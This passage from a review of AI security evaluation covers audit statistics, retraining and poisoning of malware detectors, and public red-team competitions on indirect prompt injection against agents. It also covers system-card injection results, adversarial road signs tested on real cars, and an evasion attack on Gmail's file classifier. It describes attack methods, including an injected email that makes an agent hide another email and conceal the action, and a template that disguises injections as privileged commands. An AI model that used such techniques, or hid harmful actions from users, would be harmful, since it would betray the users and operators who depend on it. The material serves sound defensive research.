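The rise of 0.02 is about 2.9 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large in only about 2 of every 1,000 audits. This assumes the 5% is exact. If it came from an earlier audit of 1,000 cases, which has its own sampling error, the rise is only about 1.9 standard errors, which is suggestive at most. An operator who audits every week and investigates any rise of at least two standard errors will also get about one false alarm a year from chance alone.

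Rare attacks are harder to detect by auditing random cases. If the true rate of attacks is p, the probability that 1,000 random cases contain none is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so an audit that finds no attacks rules out only rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A system that handles a million cases a month could still receive about 3,000 attacks in that time. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 0.6%.

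Random audits are also inefficient when the errors that matter occur only in a small class. If 10% of apps are malware, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 100 that help estimate the share of malware the detector misses. A rise in that share from 30% to 40% would be only about 2.2 standard errors, and at 80 reviews a day the audit would take nearly two weeks. Operators can review more of the suspicious cases and give each less weight in the estimate, but they still need a random sample of the rest, because successful attacks are among the cases the system passed as harmless.

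Before an update goes live, an operator can run the new version in shadow, where it receives copies of real inputs but only the old version's outputs take effect. To compare error counts on a yes-or-no decision, reviewers need to check only the cases where the two versions disagree, because exactly one of them is right in each. If the versions disagree on 200 of 10,000 cases and the old one is right in 120 of those, the new one made 40 more errors. Shadow running is less informative for agents. The operator has to replace the new agent's tools with simulated ones so that it doesn't, for example, send a customer a second email, and the simulated tools may not respond as the real ones would.

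If something goes wrong anyway, the operator can roll back to the previous version, but only if they have kept all of it, including the model, instructions, filter rules and document index. A rollback brings back the old version's weaknesses. It doesn't recall messages that an agent has already sent, and it leaves any poisoned document or memory in place unless the operator restores earlier copies of those too. If the operator rents the model, the provider may have withdrawn the old one.

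### Does frequent retraining help?

Raff and colleagues recommend frequent retraining so that attacks prepared against an earlier version of a model stop working. McFadden and colleagues' results on Android malware suggest that retraining alone does little to achieve this. The researchers updated detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps, chosen because the detector was unsure about them, and measured how well attackers performed over three years after training against the original detectors. Some of the detectors had also gone through adversarial training, in which developers attack the detector themselves and add the disguised malware that evades it to its training data.

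| How the developers train the detector | Average F1 over time | Attack success, attacker knows the detector | Attack success, attacker sees only verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, no updates | 0.27 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining | 0.50 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training before release, no updates | 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training before release, then ordinary monthly retraining | 0.48 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
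| Adversarial training before release and every month | 0.49 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Monthly retraining nearly doubled the detection score but barely hindered the attackers. It also weakened detectors that had been hard to fool, raising the attackers' success rate from almost nothing to about 20%. Ordinary retraining apparently overwrites part of what the detector learned from adversarial training, and repeating the adversarial training each month prevents this.

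The very low rates in the table make the defence look stronger than it is, because the attackers never retrained and the developers had used the same attack method to prepare. New attackers trained against the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time on average. In another experiment, the researchers hardened detectors using half of the available pieces of harmless code. Attackers limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for attackers with the full set.

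When a model changes, individual attacks stop working more often than the methods that produced them. Mitra's saved jailbreaks mostly failed on other generations of Gemma, but the same search program found new ones for each generation. McFadden and colleagues' program likewise keeps a general strategy for disguising malware and adjusts when a detector catches it. Retraining should therefore hinder an attacker who prepares a single attack and can't test it first, but do little against one who can keep trying.

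Attackers can also exploit retraining. In the set-up that Yang and colleagues studied, reviewers label the most unusual-looking apps, which are then added to the next training set. An attacker adds a backdoor trigger, a particular pattern of features, to harmless apps and uploads them to a malware-sharing service. The reviewers correctly label the apps as harmless, but the retrained classifier may learn to treat the trigger as a sign of harmlessness, and the attacker can then add it to malware. The drift alarm may even help the attacker by selecting these unusual apps for training. The experiments assume that every newly added app comes from the attacker, which is close to the worst case.

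More frequent updates give attackers more opportunities to poison a detector. If each update had a 5% chance of letting in an effective poison, a year of monthly updates would have a 46% chance of letting in at least one, compared with 19% for quarterly updates. The chance per update may well differ between the two schedules, because a quarterly update takes in more data at once. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) favours retraining only when an alarm detects drift, which would reduce the number of updates. But an attacker who can upload odd-looking files might then be able to choose when an update happens. Kan and colleagues favour regular retraining, which seems the better default for Android detectors because they decay so fast.

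Jin and Lee (2025), in *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, object that frequent updates are reactive and that new weaknesses can appear faster than any schedule of repairs can fix them. They want developers to expose systems to deliberate, contained stress during deployment and learn from the failures. How often attackers outpace repairs is an open question because, according to Talluri, no academic laboratory runs long, large-scale field studies of adversarial drift. Monthly adversarial training is a modest version of what Jin and Lee propose, and it barely reduced detection in McFadden and colleagues' tests. This training doesn't address poisoning, so developers also need to limit how much new training data any one source can supply and test each retrained model on data that outsiders can't contribute to.

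## Red-team competitions and developers' own tests

In a red-team competition, many people attack the same models in mock settings, and the organisers pay them for successful attacks. Participants see how each model responds and can try again. Developers run similar tests before they release a model, often with an automated attacker, and publish the results in a system card, a document on the model's abilities and safety.

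### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition that Gray Swan AI, a security-testing company, ran with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools such as email or a shop's order system, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking.

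Each scenario began partway through a conversation. In one, a user had asked an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controlled the text of a single marketing email and had to make the agent mark a different email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of its summary. The harmful action always resembled the agent's existing work, which made it harder to spot. For example, an attacker might have to make a coding agent add a security hole to the program it was debugging.

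Attackers succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of 19,600 attempts, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of 12,000. Two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. These results exclude four trial scenarios. In the other 37, attackers beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in every scenario and Opus 4.5 in 13. Successful attacks on every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace.

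General ability predicted robustness poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Across all models, the correlation between science score and attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more.

These rates depend on whether successes are divided by attempts or by submissions. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response, and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted about 68,000 attempts, and the overall success rate was 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission. The published rates for each model are per attempt, which better reflects an attacker's effort because a real attacker also makes attempts that fail.

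Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection. The attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Providers also switched off any filters that normally protect their models. However, the rates average attempts by beginners and experts, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. An expert with the same information would probably beat the average. The competition also excluded attacks that develop over several turns, and most models ran without extended reasoning, so a product with different settings could do better or worse.

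### Keeping the attack hidden

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply gave the user no sign of the injection or the harmful action. Dziemian and colleagues added the requirement about the reply because users usually read only the final reply. Many products also show a log of the agent's actions, but these logs are often too long and complicated for a person to check.

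Up to two judges decided whether an attack had worked. A program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment and sometimes whether the reply misled the user about what the agent had done. The attack had to score above 7 on each criterion. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, two used only the language model, and seven used only the program and so didn't test concealment.

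This requirement lowered the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the second judge, which gives the published 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 24% of harmful actions passed the second judge, so its published 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The higher figures are relevant for harm that nobody can undo, such as sending money to a thief, because the harm is done even if the agent tells the user. The lower figures are more useful when the user could reverse the action if they knew about it, as with an email wrongly marked as read.

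### How attacks transferred between models

After the competition, the researchers collected 2,679 successful attacks, taking up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and replayed them on all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, the most vulnerable model in this test, and 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5. Attacks that have already worked once succeed more often than first attempts, most of which fail. The newer Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but nobody had written attacks against Gemini 3 Pro during the competition.

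Attacks that had beaten robust models also worked on many others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL almost never worked on Claude models, with success rates of 0% on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore benefit from practising on the most robust one available. Participants may have adapted attacks that worked on one model for use on another, which would make the attacks look more transferable than they are.

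One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel, so that the injected text looked like a privileged command. A developer who trains a model to ignore this template could block many successful attacks at once without making the model any better at resisting new kinds of attack.

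Attacks also failed fairly often when replayed on the model they had originally succeeded against. Even for the Claude and GPT models, whose replay success rates were at least as high as most, the researchers report only that half or more of the replays succeeded. They had tested each attack only once during the competition, so some of the 8,648 successes were partly luck, and some of the failures might have succeeded on a second try.

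### Why the 2025 competition reported nearly 100%

An earlier Gray Swan competition seems to have found agents far more vulnerable. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which ran in March and April 2025 with 22 models, 44 scenarios and $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack the agents and caused over 62,000 policy violations, such as showing a user another patient's medical records. The paper reports that most agents broke their rules in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 queries.

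That figure is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives a rate of 3.4%, almost the same as the 3.2% in 2026. Zou and colleagues' average of 12.7% is higher because they count successes per user session, which can contain several attempts. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks by the user in 5.7%.

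The near-100% result also comes from replayed attacks. After the contest, the researchers built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. One query from this collection caused a violation in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Starting with thousands of attacks that have already worked on some model gives an attacker a large advantage over starting with none.

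The two contests also had different rules. The 2025 contest included direct attacks by users, counted forbidden text as well as forbidden actions, and didn't require the attack to stay hidden. Participants in 2026 had a harder task but faced newer models, so the similar rates per attempt don't show that models have stayed equally vulnerable.

The share of scenarios in which attackers succeeded is a slightly better comparison. In 2025, they succeeded against every model in every scenario, while in 2026 they failed against Opus 4.5 in 24 of 37. But the 2025 attackers averaged about 1,900 attempts for each combination of model and scenario, compared with about 320 per scenario against Opus 4.5. With six times as many attempts, the 2026 attackers might have succeeded in several more scenarios.

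### What the system cards report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives separate results for coding, computer use and browsing. For the first two, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario. In the browser test, professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, and each scenario had ten attempts. The results below are for models using extended reasoning.

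| Setting | Model | Attempts that succeed, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Attempts that succeed, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
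| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests were probes, which inspect tool output before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The browser test used auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. The probes helped a good deal in coding but much less in computer use, where Opus 4.8 was still vulnerable in more than half the scenarios.

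Without safeguards, Opus 5 was far more robust than Opus 4.8 on every measure. Part of the gap in coding may come from the attacker, which Anthropic optimised against an earlier set of models and then used on the latest ones. If the earlier set included Opus 4.8, the attacker was optimised against Opus 4.8 but not Opus 5. The improvement was about as large in computer use, where Anthropic optimised the attacker directly against the test cases. However, the computer use test has only 14 scenarios, so Opus 5's single failure is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about a third.

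A good result in one setting is weak evidence of robustness in another. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding but 29.7% in the browser test without safeguards. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, was 0.93% in the browser, lower than for Opus 5. Extended reasoning also has no consistent effect. It lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

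Press reports have generally quoted the cards' numbers correctly, but what the numbers measure is easy to misread. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards, and both figures match the Opus 5 card. But an attacker with 200 attempts got through in 23 of 40 scenarios, or 58%.

For Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card came out in February 2026, VentureBeat reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the reported rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in the later computer-use test, so they are almost certainly the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt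 succeeded.

The coding figures for Anthropic's models rose from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 7.03% for Opus 4.8. The models may have become much easier to attack, but a stronger attacker or harder scenarios could also explain the increase. The Opus 5 card includes no retest of Opus 4.6, so readers can't tell the cause from its tables.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test included. It also cautioned that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic released two newer models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), which these results do not cover.

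### Results for OpenAI's and Google's models

OpenAI and Google publish less detail than Anthropic. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gives separate prompt-injection results for each setting, which other developers' documents don't. Most of the comparable figures for rival models come from Gray Swan's competitions or from Anthropic.

The Opus 5 card compares models on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a later round of Gray Swan's competition, which had 28 new scenarios. Anthropic chose attacks that worked on many models, and estimated how likely an attacker is to succeed within a given number of attempts.

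| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Meta's Muse Spark had the best result of any model from another company, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's other two GPT-5.6 models did worse than Sol, at 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic also tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that model's result isn't directly comparable because participants had attacked it while creating the benchmark.

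Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public interfaces, which may include such safeguards. This choice favoured the competitors. The results still call for caution, mainly because Anthropic helped to build the benchmark and may have known more about this kind of attack when training its models.

### Three tests of Claude Opus 4.5

Published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 range from 0.5%, in the 2026 competition, to 63%. In a browser test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment, and 8.0% of the attacks the model encountered succeeded. An older set of safeguards lowered the rate only to 7.6%, while an improved set lowered it to 1.4%.

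The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the highest rate, from a Gray Swan benchmark. It reports attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The benchmark was evidently ART, since the contents page of Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 lists ART as the test of tool use.

| Test of Opus 4.5 | Source of the attacks | What the rate counts | Success rate |
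|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 competition | People writing new attacks | All attempts, most with concealment required | 0.5% |
| 2026 competition | The same people | Scenarios broken at least once | 35% |
| Browser test, no safeguards | Automated attacker | Attacks the model encountered | 8.0% |
| Browser test, improved safeguards | Automated attacker | Attacks the model encountered | 1.4% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Attacks selected from earlier successes | Success within 1 attempt | 4.7% |
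| Gray Swan benchmark | Attacks selected from earlier successes | Success within 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Attacks selected from earlier successes | Success within 100 attempts | 63% |

These rates are all correct, but they measure different things. The 0.5% includes everyone's failed drafts and mostly excludes attacks that the user could have noticed. The 4.7% is the success rate for one attempt by someone who already has a collection of strong attacks, and the 63% is the rate when that person has time to try 100 of them. For a public-facing agent that anyone can test in private, the 63% is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, although a product's filters might stop some of the attacks.

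The benchmark results also make it possible to check whether the attempts were independent. If each attempt had the same chance p of success, whatever had happened before, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% in 10 attempts and 99% in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so either the attempts weren't independent or their chances of success must have differed.

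The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The expected rates are then 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as measured. Other mixtures would also fit these three numbers, and a new kind of attack might succeed in scenarios where the current ones fail. But if something like this is right, an attacker who has failed 100 times would do better to try a different kind of attack or a different target.

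The results for newer models follow the same pattern. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 38% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, but Anthropic measured 20%. When Opus 5 operated a computer without safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attacks succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. About 7.5% of attempts worked in that scenario, so the overall average of 0.54% does not describe the success rate in any individual scenario.

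A company that deploys one agent for one job can't tell from an average across scenarios whether that agent is one of the vulnerable ones, so it has to test the agent with its own tools and documents.

### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a browser test in the Opus 5 card. No attacks succeeded in the test's 129 scenarios, but only when auto mode was on. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios. The result with auto mode isn't specific to Opus 5, since Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also had no failures and Opus 4.8 had one.

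Most of the protection seems to come from auto mode. Attackers made 1,290 attempts against each model. Against Opus 4.8, about 406 succeeded without safeguards, but only one succeeded with auto mode. This is better evidence for auto mode than the Opus 5 result, because Opus 5 resisted most of the attacks on its own, so auto mode had few left to stop.

Finding no successful attacks rules out only success rates above a certain limit. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations in which people use the product, up to about 2.3% of those situations could still be breakable, at 95% confidence. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would lower the limit to about 0.23%, but that assumes the ten attempts in each scenario were independent, and the other results suggest they weren't.

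Anthropic selected the scenarios so that the model always saw the attack, rather than sampling them at random. This makes the test harder than ordinary browsing, where the agent may never open the malicious page, but each attacker had only ten attempts per scenario. Anthropic calls the test adaptive in the card but doesn't say whether the red-teamers revised their attacks against auto mode itself. Attacks revised in that way got past the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested.

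Anthropic expects auto mode to be hard to attack successfully because an attack has to get past both the probes, which check incoming data, and the classifier, which checks outgoing actions. If each missed one attack in 20 and their failures were independent, only one attack in 400 would get past both. But an attack that disguises a harmful action as a routine part of the user's task could make the two layers more likely to fail together.

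The card reports results with no safeguards and with auto mode, but not with the probes alone. That leaves out a common case, because Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, always uses the probes but lets users leave auto mode off. The injection results also don't show how often auto mode blocks harmless actions, which would affect how many people leave it on. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

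### Who runs the tests, and what the models have seen

Gray Swan organised both competitions, built the benchmarks from their results and supplies the automated attacker in Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests. If its scenarios or judges miss something, all of these results may miss it too. The companies that make the models are also involved. Anthropic proposed the 2026 competition, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and employees of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI co-wrote the paper.

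The competition had some protections against bias. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave feedback on the scenarios and scoring. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, because the website showed each participant a different set of made-up names for the models. Several sponsors' models also did badly. Meta's SecAlign-70B, for instance, was more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT models, even though it was trained specifically to resist injections.

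Developers may train their models on the same families of attacks that later tests use. After the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights. They gave the full dataset only to the two government bodies, and published 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but on no closed model. Sharing attacks helps developers fix real weaknesses, but a high score on a later benchmark may then partly reflect training on earlier attacks.

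Scores on ART improved quickly. In 2025, Opus 4.5 failed in 63% of cases within 100 attempts. By July 2026, Anthropic had retired the benchmark because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases. The models may have become better at ignoring instructions in their data, or better at recognising attacks like those from spring 2025, and it isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own results, where attacks succeeded least often in coding (2.51%, compared with 4.82% for other tool use). They suggest this is because their coding scenarios came from real transcripts that resemble the models' safety training data.

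Anthropic says its models never saw the 129 browser environments during training. It doesn't say the same in its descriptions of the coding, computer-use and Gray Swan tests. Even new environments can contain familiar kinds of attack, so a stricter test would also need attackers whose earlier work the developer hadn't received. Gray Swan plans more competitions with new scenarios, and Anthropic was still setting up a programme to pay outsiders for attacks on Opus 5 when it published the card.

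## Tests on commercial products

Red-team competitions usually test a model in a mock-up of a product, often with the provider's filters switched off. A few research teams have attacked real products: production cars, Gmail, and agents that people install in a browser or use to write code. These tests can distinguish a component failure, in which the model gives a wrong output, from a system failure, in which the whole product does the wrong thing. But they are slow and awkward to run, and most have very few trials.

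### Altered signs and production cars

Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen that reads road signs and shows them to the driver. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system of this kind. The team, from Harman International's automotive security unit, had no access to the car's software. They designed altered speed-limit signs to fool their own classifier, trained on German road signs, and at first expected fewer than 5% of the signs to fool the car as well. A printed sign has to fool the car as it approaches and the light changes, so they optimised each design over thousands of random changes in perspective, size and brightness. They also limited the alterations to shades of grey, which a driver might take for wear or sun damage. They report that the signs consistently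 fooled the one car they used in drive-by tests.

Five years later it was still unclear whether such attacks work on cars in general. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the US. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and don't say which is which.

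The researchers focused on hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign stop the car from recognising it. They chose the three published methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests, and prepared each attack on two publicly available detectors, giving six versions for each sign. Nobody had released the code, so they rebuilt the methods with advice from the original researchers. Two of the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the originals, and the third did better (84.5% against 60.5%).

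The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph, three times for each version. An attack succeeded only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign. Some cars recognise only one of the two kinds of sign, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign and attack.

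| Car | Sign | Attack versions that worked | Still remembers the sign after 20 to 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two versions that worked on C2 did so in all three runs, although the original papers had reported transfer rates of only 18.9% and 46.1% for their methods. The other 28 combinations failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. The method with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its original paper reported that it had fooled an unnamed commercial model.

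### What a car remembers

Earlier research usually measured success as the share of camera frames in which an attack fooled the model. This measure is a poor predictor of the car's behaviour because some cars keep a sign in memory after it leaves the camera's view. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there. The researchers call this spatial memorisation, meaning that the car stores the sign with its location and clears the record only after passing that place.

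To beat this memory, a sticker has to hide the sign at every moment when the car could recognise it. A false sign has to fool the car only once. As an illustration, suppose that the camera takes 20 frames of a sign, that one detection is enough to store it, and that the frames are independent. A sticker that hides the sign in 90% of single frames then hides it in all 20 with probability

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

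A false sign that the model accepts in only 10% of frames appears at least once with probability

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

The false sign works about seven times as often as the sticker against the whole system, although the sticker does nine times as well when measured by single frames.

Real frames aren't independent, because a sticker that fools the model at 20 metres will probably still fool it at 19. If every frame gave the same result, the memory would make no difference and the rates would stay at 90% and 10%. Real cases presumably fall between that extreme and full independence.

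Wang and colleagues' own measure groups the frames into moments just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the model can recognise a normal sign from d metres away, the car travels at speed v, and storing a sign takes t seconds, the number of moments is

m = d / (v × t)

The chance of hiding the sign throughout is the product of the chances at each moment. If d is 30 metres and t is half a second, a car at 30 mph has four or five moments, and a sticker with an 80% chance of working at each moment has about a 37% chance of hiding the sign throughout. At 5 mph the car has about 27 moments, and the chance falls well below 1%. Successive moments look more alike at low speed, so the real effect of speed is probably smaller. Still, the slow driving in the car park may have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

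When the researchers applied this measure to academic models, the average transfer success rate of the three hiding methods fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to what they saw in the cars. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, one method's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%.

Memory may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. C2 remembers signs, yet it is the only car on which any attack succeeded. C1 forgot stop signs within 20 seconds and still resisted all six versions. The researchers tested no gap shorter than 20 seconds, so C1 may keep a sign for a few seconds, which would be enough at road speed. The attacks may also have failed because the models in the cars differ too much from the academic ones. Map data is an unlikely explanation, because no map would include a temporary sign on the roof of a car park.

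A later test fits the prediction about false signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports showing false signs to two commercial systems, with ten drives in each scenario. A 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning appeared on the car's display 97% of the time overall. The researchers cleared the car's memory between drives, so an early success couldn't cause later ones. The attacks differed from those in the hiding study, and the cars may have too, so the gap between 97% and 6.67% can't be attributed to memory alone.

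The harm depends on how the car uses the signs it detects. If it only displays them, the driver can still look at the road. A car that reacts to signs by itself, as Wang and colleagues say Teslas can, might brake suddenly or speed.

### Gmail's file sorter

Gmail checks each attachment for malware in three steps. It compares the file with signatures of known malware, identifies the file's type, and sends it to a scanner for that type, such as a PDF scanner. Running the most advanced scanners on every attachment would be too slow and expensive.

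Part of the second step is Magika, a neural network that reads only the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file. It works well on ordinary files. *Magika* (2024), the paper that introduced it, estimates that every day the model sends scanners for Microsoft Office documents several million files that older methods would not have sent them.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues attacked Magika with Gmail's permission. All of them worked at Google or Google DeepMind at the time, and two, Nasr and Carlini, also took part in the re-test of 12 defences against jailbreaks and injections. Google had published Magika's code and parameters, and Gmail used the same version, so outsiders had white-box access to a model in production, which is rare.

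The researchers adapted a gradient attack on language models to find the bytes that, if changed, would be most likely to make the network misidentify a file. When the files didn't have to open afterward, changing five bytes in each made Magika misidentify 90% of 1,130 files of 113 types. To keep the files working, the researchers then limited the attack to bytes that don't affect what a file does, such as those in comments. For seven common formats, including PDFs and Word documents, changing 13 of these bytes was enough in 90% of cases.

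Magika sends files to specialised scanners, which check whether they are malicious. Fooling Magika doesn't make the scanners less accurate, but it keeps the file from reaching the right one. Suppose, for illustration, that the PDF scanner catches 99% of malicious PDFs and the other scanners catch 10% of them. If Magika sends 97% of malicious PDFs to the PDF scanner, the system catches about 96%. If an attacker causes 90% to be sent to other scanners, the system catches about 19%, and even a perfect PDF scanner would raise that by only 0.1 percentage points.

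The 90% failure rate was measured for Magika alone, and Gmail also uses file extensions. It refuses .exe files and appears to send anything ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner, whatever Magika's output. To test the whole pipeline, the researchers took one malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't detect, removed its extension, and altered it to mislead both Magika and older file-type tools. Gmail delivered it to a second account that they controlled. The file opened on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to rename it, because a file without an extension may not open when clicked.

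The researchers then looked for a defence. Keeping the production model's parameters secret was not enough, because an attacker could train substitute models on similar files and look for an alteration that fooled many of them at once. Such alterations usually fooled the real model too. Changing the network design or the parts of the file it read made attacks harder but didn't stop an attacker with plenty of computing power. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when it covered changes of 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it covered 15.

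The defence that Gmail adopted uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to scramble the bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. An attacker without the key can't train a close substitute. Even an attack using 512 substitutes trained on other keys misled the model only 20% of the time when it changed 50 bytes. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Using more rounds of AES made the network much less accurate on ordinary files.

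The figures from before and after the fix describe different attackers. The attacker who needed 13 bytes had a copy of the model. The one who succeeded 20% of the time with 50 bytes had neither a copy nor the key, and prepared every attack on substitute models. Nasr and colleagues accept that a large search against the live system could still get past the defence. An attacker could run such a search by emailing altered files to their own account. The byte count is useful for comparing defences but is a poor measure of an attack's difficulty, because attackers aren't limited to 50 bytes. Most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 free bytes near the start of a file, where the recipient won't notice them.

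### Agents that trust the wrong facts

An email agent can do harm if it is wrong about who sent an email, even if it ignores every instruction in the emails it reads. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits such mistakes in several widely used agents. The Hacker News reported the attack in July 2026.

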